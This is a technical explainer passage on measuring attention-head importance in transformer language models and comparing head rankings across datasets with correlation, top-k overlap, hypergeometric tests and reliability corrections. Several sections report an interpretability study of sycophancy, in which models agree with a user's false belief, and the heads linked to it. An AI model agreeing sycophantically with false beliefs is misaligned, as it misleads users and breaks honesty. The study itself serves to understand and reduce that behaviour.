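# Does the importance of an attention head depend on the dataset?

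## What does it mean to call an attention head important?

An attention head is one of the small units that run in parallel in every layer of a transformer, the neural-network design behind current large language models. Heads carry information from one position in a text to another. BERT-base, a 2018 language model used in much of the early work, has 144 heads, and some newer models have more than a thousand. Researchers score each head by how much it contributes to the model's output, then rank the heads. They use the ranking to draw scientific conclusions about which heads perform a task and practical ones about which heads can be removed.

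Every such score is computed by running the model on some dataset, so a different dataset might rank the heads differently. If the ranking stays the same across datasets, it describes something about the model's structure. Otherwise, it only identifies the heads that are important on the data used, and deleting the rest may harm the model's performance on inputs that the data left out. People also use "important" for at least four different measurements, which need to be distinguished before comparing rankings across datasets.

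### What a head does, and how to switch one off

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each one. Each layer adds to this vector. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, an attention head in a model that generates text reads from the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, gives each position a weight, gathers information according to those weights, and adds the result to the current stream.

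Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, write this as follows, where $q$ is the vector at the current position and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the vectors the head can draw on:

$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q^\top W_q^\top W_k x_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Att}_h(x) = W_o \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i W_v x_i$$

The $W$s are learned matrices, and each head has its own set. $W_q$ and $W_k$ determine where the head attends. They produce a match score for every position, and the softmax turns these scores into positive weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1. $W_v$ and $W_o$ determine what the head copies from those positions and in what form the copy reaches the residual stream. An importance score that measures only the $\alpha_i$ therefore leaves out what the head copies.

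Standard descriptions of the transformer lay the heads' outputs end to end and multiply them by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same result as adding the heads up, an equivalence that *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) spells out and that *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) uses to separate the contributions of individual heads. Once the layer is a sum, it is easy to put a switch in front of each term:

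$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{N_h} \xi_h \,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$$

Setting the mask variable $\xi_h$ to 1 leaves the head unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the head's contribution without retraining or otherwise changing the model. The heads' contributions add up only within their own layer. Later layers process that sum non-linearly, so the effects of two heads on the final output need not be additive.

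### Removing the head

The most direct score is the drop in performance when a researcher sets one mask to zero, an operation called ablation. With $P$ for performance on a dataset $D$, such as accuracy:

$$\Delta_h = P(D;\ \text{all } \xi = 1) - P(D;\ \xi_h = 0)$$

Michel and colleagues tested an English-to-French translation model that scored 36.05 BLEU, a measure of how closely machine translations match human ones. They removed the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder (the part that reads the source sentence) one at a time. Only 8 removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of those improved it. The largest drop was 0.53 BLEU and the largest gain was 0.24. So $\Delta_h$ can be negative, which means that the head makes the translations worse.

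Ablation is causal evidence. If performance falls when a head is removed, the model was relying on something the head supplied, given that every other head was in place. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which take over a head's function when it is removed. For example, a model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". If a head that copies the name is removed, a backup head starts copying it. In one study the paper cites, this compensation made up about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation showed less than a third of the original head's importance. A small drop can therefore mean either that the head does nothing on this dataset or that it does a lot and a backup head replaced it.

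The score also depends on what replaces the head's output. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning inside the network, and *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for this kind of analysis, classes zero ablation as outside the model's normal range by construction. Some of the damage may come from later layers receiving inputs unlike any in training. Mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output, is less disruptive, but that average is taken over a dataset, so the data now affects the score through both the test inputs and the replacement.

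*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) gives every head a mask between 0 and 1 and fits all the masks together to make the correct text as likely as possible. It does this once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head is facilitating if its mask stays high both times, interfering if it stays low both times, and irrelevant if it follows the push. On a syntax task, across four models of the Llama 3 family, between 68% and 73% of heads counted as facilitating in at least one of ten fits with different random seeds, but at most 1.5% did so in all ten. Since the task was the same throughout, it seems that many different combinations of heads can perform it, and that a head's role depends on which others are switched on.

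### Estimating the effect from the slope

Testing heads by removal requires one run over the dataset per head. Michel and colleagues proposed a shortcut that measures how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the model's error, which training reduces) is to a small change in the mask.

$$I_h = \underset{x \in D}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \big|\partial \mathcal{L}(x) / \partial \xi_h\big| = \underset{x \in D}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \big|\mathrm{Att}_h(x) \cdot \nabla_h \mathcal{L}(x)\big|$$

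The second form follows from the chain rule, because $\xi_h$ only scales $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$. $\nabla_h \mathcal{L}(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output, and the mean runs over the inputs $x$ in the dataset $D$. If the loss were linear in $\xi_h$, its slope would equal the change in loss from switching the head off, apart from the sign, which the absolute value discards. One forward and one backward pass, the same work as a training step, give the slopes for all heads at once.

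Michel and colleagues removed heads in order of $I_h$, lowest first, and could take out 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT with no noticeable loss. This order beat the one from the single-head removals, even though $I_h$ is a shortcut for ablation. The result makes more sense given that the two scores measure somewhat different things. The removal score was a signed change in BLEU or accuracy, while $I_h$ is an unsigned change in a smoother quantity.

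The loss is not linear in $\xi_h$, so the slope near $\xi_h = 1$ describes the effect of a small change, not of removing the head by setting $\xi_h$ to 0. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two ways in which a related gradient estimate misses components with real effects. In the first, an attention weight is so close to its limit that the local slope is nearly flat, although a large change would move it. This mostly affects estimates for the queries and keys inside a head. In the second, a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers almost cancel, and a small error in estimating either one makes the total look negligible. A low gradient score is therefore weaker evidence that a head is irrelevant than a low ablation score.

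One fix is to add up the gradients at many points between no attention and full attention. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) does this at 20 steps and multiplies the sum by the attention weights. It scores a head by its largest resulting value on each example, averaged over examples. On MNLI, a dataset where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, BERT kept about 60% accuracy with only the top 10% of heads by this score, and about 40% with the top 10% by the gradient score of Michel and colleagues.

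The ranking of heads also depends on a less visible choice, which is how the scores are rescaled before sorting. Michel and colleagues rescale them within each layer. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) offers that method and a global one, which divides every score by the total for the whole model. Global rescaling doesn't change the order of the heads, but rescaling by layer can reverse it. For example, if each score is divided by its layer's total, a head with a score of 3 in a layer that totals 30 gets 0.1, while a head with a score of 1 in a layer that totals 2 gets 0.5.

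### Swapping in a value from another input

Activation patching, the method most circuit researchers now prefer to plain ablation, replaces the head's output with the output it had on a different input. Kramár and colleagues define the effect, for an original input $x$, an altered input $x'$ and an output measure $m$, as

$$I(h; x, x') = m\big(\mathcal{M}(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h \leftarrow h(x')))\big) - m\big(\mathcal{M}(x)\big)$$

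where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and "do" means overwriting the head's value in the middle of the run. The score for a head is an average of this over many pairs $(x, x')$.

Patching is attractive because it is precise. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" picks out the heads that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from the Italian version of the prompt picks out the heads that track language. A head could rank first in one comparison and not appear in the other, even though the original prompt is the same. Patching detects only what differs between $x$ and $x'$, so a head that handles "the answer is a place" would score zero in the Colosseum–Louvre comparison.

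How important a head looks also depends on the direction of the swap. Moving a value from the altered run into the original one (noising) tests whether the head is necessary, and moving the original value into the altered run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, so both look useless. Denoising either one restores the answer, so both look important. If the model needs both heads together, noising either one removes the answer, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

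### Looking at where the head attends

The last kind of score leaves the model alone and reads off the attention weights. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, give the general form for models that take images and text:

$$a_h(i, x) = \sum_{j \in T_x} A^{(h)}_{ij}(x), \qquad M_h = \underset{x \in D}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \ \underset{i \in Q_x}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \ a_h(i, x)$$

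$A^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$ when working at position $i$, and $a_h$ adds up the weight that lands on the target $T_x$, such as the part of the image that a question is about. $Q_x$ is the set of positions whose attention the researcher reads, such as the words of the question or the last token of the prompt. The text-only versions are similar. For example, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) averages each head's scores over 128 constructed sequences, and one of these scores is the mean weight that each position gives to itself.

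These scores take little compute and are easy to interpret, but they establish only a correlation. Hao and colleagues found that some heads in BERT attend heavily to the marker separating two sentences but have almost no influence on the prediction. In their pruning tests, their attribution score was a much better guide than average attention to which heads mattered.

*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ranked the attention heads in four vision-language models in two ways: by whether most of a head's attention to the images fell on the right one, and by whether a small trained network could identify the right image from the head's output. The two top-100 lists shared only 35 to 47 heads. Removing the heads on both lists damaged the models' answers most consistently, while the effect of removing heads on only one list was harder to distinguish from that of removing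 random heads. Attention-pattern scores therefore seem useful for finding candidate heads, but insufficient on their own to show that a head is important.

### The dataset is inside the average

All four scores summarise what happens over a set of inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) make this point formally for the connections between components in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, and the same reasoning applies to heads. The causal effect is defined for one input and one altered input, and "importance" is the expected value of that effect over a distribution of such pairs. They call the effect a random variable rather than a fixed property of the component. In GPT-2 small, where they could compute the effect exactly, its standard deviation across inputs was often about half its mean.

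How one takes the average can decide the ranking. Here are two heads with invented effects on two inputs, where a positive number means that the head helps:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Signed average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Head B | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By the signed average, head B is important and head A does nothing, but by the absolute average, A matters four times as much as B. Both results are valid, because the signed average measures how much a head improves performance overall and the absolute average measures how much the model's outputs depend on it.

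If a share $p$ of the inputs resembles input 1 and the rest resemble input 2, head A's signed average is $2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2$, which exceeds head B's 0.5 once $p$ passes 62.5%. The order flips because the dataset contains more of one kind of text, even though the model and each head's effect on each input are unchanged. The absolute averages stay at 2 and 0.5 whatever the mix. Their weakness is that random fluctuations can't cancel out, so a head with small, erratic effects never averages down to zero.

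Published scores differ in whether positive and negative effects can cancel across examples. Michel and colleagues take absolute values before averaging in their gradient score, and say this is crucial to stop positive and negative examples from nullifying each other, but their ablation score is signed. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of an average, but estimate it by taking absolute values before averaging. When a gradient ranking and an ablation ranking disagree, part of the disagreement may come simply from this difference in averaging.

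The ranking also depends on the output measure. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to the model's raw score for a word can raise that word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is cruder still, because a head gets credit only on examples where it changes the answer. A causal ranking of heads therefore depends on the model, the dataset, the output measure and the intervention. A ranking based on attention patterns depends on the model, the dataset and the choice of which positions to read. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results don't describe the model's behaviour outside the prompts used.

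### Four ways the ranking could change

"Does the ranking depend on the dataset?" covers several questions, and they have different answers.

- A new sample of the same data. The source, task and method stay put, and only the individual examples differ. Disagreement here is sampling noise, and more examples should shrink it.
- A new corpus for the same task. The model still translates, or still judges whether one sentence follows from another, but the text comes from somewhere else. The cross-dataset test of Michel and colleagues was of this kind.
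- A new task, such as sentiment in place of inference. Here a different ranking might be exactly what a sensible division of labour would produce.
- A new prompt or scoring method. The underlying examples can stay the same while the wording of the question, the altered input or the formula changes.

The effects of method, dataset and sampling noise on a head's ranking are easy to confuse in practice. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) compared its own ranking of 1,152 heads with a published one, and acknowledged that the two differed in both method and dataset. The published ranking used attention instead of patching, and comic strips instead of the new paper's task. To separate the two, the paper recomputed the attention score on its own task, so that only the method could explain any remaining difference. Sampling noise is harder to remove, because comparing two corpora also means comparing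 two samples.

Papers also don't always draw the same line between data and method. Méloux and colleagues count a paraphrased prompt as a change in the data. Kadir and Sonntag treat the type of question as one of three choices built into the score, along with the corpus and the positions whose attention it measures. Both approaches are defensible, but a report that rankings are "stable across datasets" could refer to new examples, new sources or just new wording.

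## How can two head rankings be compared?

Scoring every head in a model on two datasets gives two lists of scores. The lists can agree in the size of the scores, in the order of the heads, or only in which heads score highest. Each kind of agreement has its own measure, and the same two lists can agree closely by one measure and poorly by another.

### Correlation across all heads

Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves. If head $h$ scores $a_h$ on one dataset and $b_h$ on the other, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the two averages, then

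$$r = \frac{\sum_h (a_h - \bar a)(b_h - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_h (a_h - \bar a)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_h (b_h - \bar b)^2}}$$

In a Pearson correlation, each head contributes the product of its differences from the two datasets' average scores, so a few extreme heads can determine the result. For example, if 999 heads have unrelated scores on the two datasets, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on each, and one more head scores 100 on both, the correlation is about 0.91, almost entirely because of that one head.

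Extreme heads occur in practice. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared head rankings on two tasks across a range of language models. In one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, the first-layer heads had outputs about 100 times as large as those in other layers, and they dominated the ranking.

Spearman's coefficient replaces each score with its rank and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If there are no ties, this simplifies to

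$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_h$ is the difference between a head's two ranks and $N$ is the number of heads. The head that scored 100 now counts only as first in the list. The drawback is that every head carries the same weight, including the many heads with scores near zero, whose order is mostly noise.

For example, suppose that only 50 of 1,000 heads matter, and that those 50 come first in both datasets' rankings, in the same order. If the order of the other 950 is random, Spearman's coefficient is only about 0.14. If instead the 950 unimportant heads keep their order and the top 50 are in random order, the coefficient is above 0.999, even though the two top-eight lists share only one or two heads on average.

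Rounding can also disturb the order. *HydraHead* (2026), which scored heads on finding facts in long texts, reports that one low-precision number format can give different heads the same score. It adds that individual ranks are noisy even when the selected set of heads is robust, so it pools the heads found by five versions of its test instead of relying on exact ranks.

With 1,024 heads, a p-value adds little to the correlation between two rankings. A Spearman coefficient of 0.08 is already significant at the 1% level, but rankings that agree so weakly are poor substitutes for each other.

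### Overlap between the top heads

Researchers who want to identify the heads behind a behaviour care mostly about the top of the list. They take the $k$ highest-ranked heads from each ranking and count how many, $m$, appear in both. Some report the shared fraction $m/k$, and others report the Jaccard index, which divides $m$ by the number of heads in either list. That number is $2k - m$, because adding the two lists together counts the shared heads twice:

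$$J = \frac{m}{2k - m}, \qquad m = \frac{2kJ}{1+J}$$

Two lists that share half their heads therefore have a Jaccard index of only 0.33. The top-100 lists that Park and colleagues compared shared 35 to 47 heads, which gives an index between 0.21 and 0.31. When one paper gives $J$ and another gives $m/k$, readers can easily mistake the difference in units for a difference in stability.

Overlap ignores the order within the lists and everything below rank $k$. A head that moves from rank $k$ to rank $k+1$ drops out of the list, even if its score has barely changed. The result can also depend heavily on $k$. When Kadir and Sonntag compared rankings from two sets of images, the shared fraction fell to a third for lists of about three to eight heads and levelled off at 80–85% from about 40 heads.

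Rankings from real models can also have high overlap but low rank correlation. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found two tasks that shared 71% of their top 30% of heads but had a Spearman coefficient of 0.13. With the same overlap, ordering the heads randomly within the top 30% and the bottom 70% would give a higher coefficient, about 0.37.

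### How much overlap would chance produce?

Suppose that two rankings are unrelated. Each of the $k$ heads on the first list then has a probability of $k/N$ of being on the second. Adding this up over the $k$ heads gives the expected overlap:

$$E[m] = k \cdot \frac{k}{N} = \frac{k^2}{N}$$

In a model with 1,024 heads, two unrelated rankings would share on average 4 heads in their top 64 and about 0.06 in their top 8. Unrelated rankings would therefore normally share no heads in their top 8, so finding no overlap there doesn't show that the two datasets use systematically different heads.

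The hypergeometric test turns this into a probability. Hold the first list fixed and draw the second at random. The chance of exactly $m$ shared heads is

$$P(m) = \frac{\binom{k}{m}\binom{N-k}{k-m}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

and the p-value is the sum of these probabilities for the observed overlap and every larger one. With eight heads out of 1,024, unrelated rankings share none about 94% of the time and at least two about 0.15% of the time. So two shared heads are good evidence that the rankings are related, even though six of the eight differ. With 64 heads, unrelated rankings share none only about 1.4% of the time, so an empty overlap there would suggest that the two datasets favour different heads.

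Pandey used this test to compare sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, with what the paper calls factual lying, a task that actually asks the model whether a statement is true or false. Each task had 200 pairs of prompts, with a wrong answer in one prompt and a correct answer in the other, and the two tasks used different questions. A head's score was the size of the difference between its average last-token outputs on the wrong-answer and correct-answer prompts. The paper compared the top $k$ heads for each task, with $k$ equal to the square root of $N$, rounded up, so the overlap expected by chance is about one head in every model.

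The table gives four of the thirteen results. The Jaccard indices and the ratios to chance for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-32B are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Heads | $k$ | Shared | Shared fraction | Jaccard | Times chance | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 208 | 15 | 13 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 12 | 0.95 |
| Phi-4 | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,560 | 51 | 30 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 30 | 0.85 |
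| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 56 | 0.95 |

Phi-4's overlap exceeds chance by a larger ratio than Gemma-2-2B-IT's, although the fraction of top heads it shares is less than half as large. The ratio can't exceed $N/k$, which is about $\sqrt{N}$ here, so larger models can reach higher values. Pandey therefore also reports the shared fraction. Every row passes the hypergeometric test at $p < 0.001$, which rules out unrelated rankings but doesn't measure how much they agree, and that ranges from 40% to 87%. Pandey also varied $k$ from 5 to 50 in ten of the models, and the overlap was significant at every value.

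Overlap above chance is also weak evidence that two tasks share something specific, because some heads may be useful for almost any task. Pandey found overlaps of 4 to 7 times chance for unrelated sentiment and topic tasks, and 12 to 25 times chance for tasks that involved judging correctness. Overlap with an unrelated third task is therefore a better baseline than chance.

The chance level in such papers is worth recomputing. In a separate test that ranked heads by activation patching, Pandey reports that 3 of 15 heads were shared in Llama-3.1-8B and gives this as 2.8 times chance. With 1,024 heads, the overlap expected by chance, $k^2/N$, is 0.22 heads, so the ratio should be about 13.7. The paper's p-value of 0.001 fits 1,024 heads, so only the ratio seems to be wrong.

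### Keeping the number of heads per layer

The hypergeometric test treats all heads as interchangeable, but important heads often cluster. In OPT-66B, for example, Bansal and colleagues found them mainly in the middle layers. Two rankings that favour the same layers will share heads even if their order within each layer is unrelated.

A stricter test keeps the number of selected heads in each layer fixed and randomises only which heads they are. If the two lists contain $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ heads from layer $\ell$, which has $n_\ell$ heads in total, the expected overlap becomes

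$$E[m] = \sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell b_\ell}{n_\ell}$$

Suppose a model has 32 layers of 32 heads, and two rankings each select 64 heads, eight from each of the same eight layers. If the heads are chosen at random within each layer, the expected overlap is 16, four times the value from $k^2/N$. An observed overlap of 16 would be more than six standard deviations above chance in the plain test, but equal to the overlap expected by chance in the layer-matched test. If the two selections were concentrated in different layers, the expected overlap would fall below $k^2/N$, so the layer-matched test is stricter only when they are concentrated in the same layers.

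Gemma-3-27B-IT shows how large this effect could be. Its top 15 heads for sycophancy and its top 15 for lying had eight in common, which Pandey reports as 70.5 times chance. The model has 32 heads per layer, so if both lists came entirely from the first layer, whose outputs are unusually large, two random sets of 15 would share about seven heads. Pandey doesn't report how many of the top heads are in each layer, but did exclude the model from the per-head analysis because the shared heads' outputs pointed in nearly unrelated directions on the two tasks.

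For eight of the other models, excluding Phi-4, which had the lowest overlap, Pandey shuffled the head labels within each layer 10,000 times. The overlap was significant at $p < 0.0001$ in all eight, so layer clustering alone doesn't explain it. Pandey doesn't give the expected overlap under this layer-matched null, only ratios to the plain null, so it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from the choice of layers.

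### How well can a dataset agree with itself?

A Spearman coefficient of 0.85 between two datasets could mean that some heads change roles, or that both rankings are slightly noisy measurements of the same order. To tell these apart, researchers split one dataset into random halves, rank the heads on each half, and compare the two rankings. The result, usually averaged over many splits, is the split-half ceiling.

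In Qwen2.5-32B, Pandey found a split-half correlation of 0.87 and a correlation of 0.85 between the two tasks. The tasks therefore agree almost as well as two samples of one task. Pandey gives no split-half figure for any other model, so Phi-4's correlation of 0.80 between the tasks could reflect a real difference between them or just a noisier measurement.

The same idea works for overlap. Kadir and Sonntag divide the overlap between two settings by a ceiling, the geometric mean of the settings' split-half overlaps. If the two halves of dataset A share 98 of their top 100 heads and the two halves of dataset B share 92, the ceiling is $\sqrt{98 \times 92} \approx 95$, and an overlap of 57 between A and B is 60% of it.

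Sample size has to match in these comparisons. Each half contains only half the examples, so its ranking is noisier than one from the full dataset. Kadir and Sonntag solve this by also comparing different settings at half size. The alternative is the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the full-sample reliability from the split-half correlation $r$:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

Reliability here means the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between heads. If the real variance is $T$ and the noise variance in one half is $E$, then $r = T/(T+E)$. Averaging the two halves cuts the noise variance to $E/2$, so the reliability of the average is $T/(T+E/2)$, which equals $2r/(1+r)$.

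A correlation can also exceed the split-half value. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared language-model predictions with human survey data. On one measure, a model's predictions correlated at 0.47 with half of the respondents, while the two halves correlated at only 0.35 with each other. This can happen because the predictions have no sampling noise. Similarly, a head ranking from a very large dataset can agree with the ranking from a small sample better than the ranking from a second small sample does.

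### Correcting a correlation for noise

If the reliabilities are known, it is possible to estimate what the correlation would have been without noise. Write the measured scores as $x_h = a_h + e_h$ and $y_h = b_h + f_h$, where $a_h$ and $b_h$ are the true scores and $e_h$ and $f_h$ are independent errors. *Accounting for Experimental Noise*, a study of protein levels in yeast, explains what happens next. The errors cancel on average in the covariance, the top of the correlation formula, but they add to both variances underneath it. The measured correlation therefore shrinks:

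$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_x\, r_y}$$

Here $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the two reliabilities. *A standard for test reliability in group research* credits the formula to Spearman. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the square root of their product is about 0.63, so identical true rankings would show a correlation of about 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.38 corresponds to a corrected correlation of $0.38/0.63 \approx 0.60$.

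*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models. It measured how irrelevant text in the prompt changed each model's answers from question to question. On one benchmark, the reliability was at least 0.75 for all eight models, but the correlations between models were near zero. Noise couldn't have hidden a strong relationship, so different models were unstable on different questions.

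*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) uses a similar correction for attention heads. It calls a head-effect measurement reliable if its split-half Spearman coefficient is at least 0.6, and unresolvable if it is below 0.3. When a measurement is unresolvable, its small correlation with another quantity is not evidence that the two are unrelated. The paper treats its corrected values only as diagnostics, because it divides a correlation computed on the full data by reliabilities computed on half the data.

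That mismatch can inflate the corrected correlation. If the reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 above came from half-samples and the correlation of 0.38 from the full data, the full-sample reliabilities would be about 0.89 and 0.67, and the corrected correlation would be 0.49 instead of 0.60. For Qwen2.5-32B, it is unclear whether the reliability of 0.87 that Pandey reports describes the full sample or a half-sample. If both tasks have that reliability, the correlation of 0.85 becomes 0.98 after correction in the first case and 0.91 in the second.

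The correction also depends on assumptions that head scores may not meet:

- The errors must be independent between the two rankings. If both datasets share examples, the same unusual inputs can push both sets of scores in the same direction. The observed correlation is then too high to begin with, and the correction raises it further.
- The noise should be about the same size for every head. This is doubtful, since a head with a large effect has more room to vary from input to input. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* derives separate formulas for correlated errors and for errors that grow with the size of the measurement, and shows that noise can inflate a correlation as well as shrink it.
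- The halves must capture the kind of variation in question. If every prompt uses the same template, both halves will too, and the ceiling will include no uncertainty about the wording.
- The derivation is for Pearson correlation. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* notes that both the Spearman–Brown formula and the ceiling are only approximate for rank correlations.

Even when the assumptions hold, dividing by a small, uncertain number gives an unstable result. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated realistic psychology experiments with a true correlation of 0.80, and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation can't exceed 1.

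*Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a standard error that includes the uncertainty in the reliabilities:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{s_\rho^2}{r_x r_y} + \frac{\hat\rho^2}{4\, r_x r_y}\left(\frac{s_x^2}{r_x^2} + \frac{s_y^2}{r_y^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat\rho$ is the observed correlation, and $s_\rho$, $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard errors of the correlation and the two reliabilities. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.38 with a standard error of 0.03, and the reliabilities are 0.8 ± 0.05 and 0.5 ± 0.10. The corrected correlation of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.08, and more than half of the corresponding variance comes from the lower reliability. The formula treats the three estimates as independent, which they usually aren't if they come from the same heads and data, so 0.08 is only a rough guide.

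### Testing heads chosen on another dataset

All these measures compare rankings. Functional transfer is instead about whether heads chosen on dataset A have the expected effect on dataset B. To test this, a researcher removes or changes those heads while the model runs on B, then compares the effect with that of doing the same to B's own top heads and to random heads.

The same heads can rank highly on two tasks even if removing them has a large effect on only one. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for sycophancy and for judging true and false statements. When Pandey set the shared heads to zero, sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, but accuracy on the true-or-false task only moved from 69% to 70%. The heads ranked highly on both tasks because their outputs differed between wrong and correct prompts, and a head's output can carry that information even if the model's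 answer doesn't depend on it.

Heads chosen on dataset A might also work on dataset B even if B's own ranking puts other heads first. Nam and colleagues found that many different combinations of heads could support the same syntax task. Bansal and colleagues therefore calculated rank correlations and separately tested pruning heads for one task using another task's ranking.

The random heads in such a test also need to be matched to the chosen heads. Kadir and Sonntag replace each chosen head with a random one from the same layer, excluding the chosen heads, and count how many random sets do at least as well as the chosen set. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well, the p-value is $(b+1)/(R+1)$, so with 20 random sets it cannot fall below about 0.048.

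Matching heads by layer may not be enough if the score favours certain heads. Pandey's score measures the size of a head's output, so the paper also compared the shared heads with random heads whose output matrices were equally large. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the shared heads shifted the model's preference between agreeing and disagreeing by 0.45. Zeroing ordinary random heads shifted it by 0.01, and zeroing the size-matched heads shifted it by 0.31. About two-thirds of the apparent effect could therefore come from choosing heads with large output matrices.

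## Does the ranking hold on a new sample of the same data?

Drawing a new sample is the mildest way to change the dataset, but published results differ widely on how stable the ranking is. Some lists of top heads barely change between samples, while some circuits share less than half of their connections. The instability comes partly from averaging over a limited number of inputs and partly from how researchers use the scores to select heads or connections.

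### How precise is an average effect?

If a head's effect has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across inputs, its average over $n$ independent inputs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects for connections in GPT-2 small, and $\sigma$ was about half the mean, so 100 inputs would give a standard error of about 5% of the mean. For a fast gradient estimate of the same effects, $\sigma$ was often larger than the mean. In those cases, 100 inputs would give a standard error of at least 10% of the mean, and reducing it to 5% would take at least 400 inputs.

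A ranking depends on the differences between heads. If heads A and B have average effects $\bar e_A$ and $\bar e_B$ on the same $n$ inputs, and $r$ is the correlation between their effects across inputs, then

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar e_A - \bar e_B) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}}$$

When two heads matter most on the same inputs, $r$ is positive and some of the noise cancels in the difference between their scores, so their order can be more reliable than either score.

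For example, suppose two heads have true mean effects of 1.00 and 0.95, each head's standard deviation is half its mean, and $r$ is zero. A sample of 100 inputs puts the heads in the wrong order about 23% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 about 1% of the time. If each standard deviation equals the mean, as it might with a gradient estimate, these figures rise to 36% and 13%.

These calculations assume that the inputs are independent. If a head's effect depends on the template, a thousand prompts built from ten templates carry less information than a thousand unrelated ones, so the true standard error is larger than the formula gives.

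### What a cut-off does to near-ties

Heads with scores close to the cut-off can enter or leave the top-k set after a tiny change, and it is possible to estimate how many of them a new sample will replace. Let $s$ be the standard error of a head's score, and let $g$ be the number of heads per unit of score around the cut-off. If $g$ is roughly constant there and the noise is normal, then two independent samples give top-k sets that differ by about

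$$\text{heads replaced} \approx \frac{g\,s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,g\,s$$

The product $gs$ is the number of heads in a band of scores one standard error wide. If 20 heads fall in that band, about 11 of the top 64 will change. The two sets then have a Jaccard index of about 0.71, even though no head's score has moved by much more than its standard error. Quadrupling the number of inputs halves both $s$ and the number of heads that change. If the cut-off falls in a wide gap between scores, almost none of the top heads will change, however noisy the lower part of the ranking is.

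Replacing one item lowers the Jaccard index more in a small set. The index is 0.97 after replacing one head in a top 64, but 0.75 after replacing one item in a set of seven.

### Resampling the data behind a circuit

In the most detailed resampling study, which is about circuits, Méloux and colleagues tested EAP-IG, a gradient-based method that scores the connections between a model's components. Their results are only indirect evidence about head rankings, since GPT-2 small has 144 heads but more than 32,000 such connections, counting the inputs to a head's queries, keys and values separately.

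EAP-IG runs the model on an original input and an altered one. It scores each connection by multiplying the difference in activation by the gradient of the output measure, averaged over several steps between the two inputs. The selection procedure takes the 30 connections with the largest absolute scores and adds more, up to 2,000, until they form a path from the input to the output. Many of the final circuits have fewer than 30 connections, presumably because the procedure discards connections that aren't on a complete path. If so, when one connection falls below the cut-off, the procedure can discard others as well.

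The study used three tasks:

- Name completion. After "Lisa and Sara went to the garden. Lisa gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Sara".
- Greater-than. After "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11", it should give two digits above 42.
- Subject–verb agreement. After a singular or plural noun, it should choose the matching verb form.

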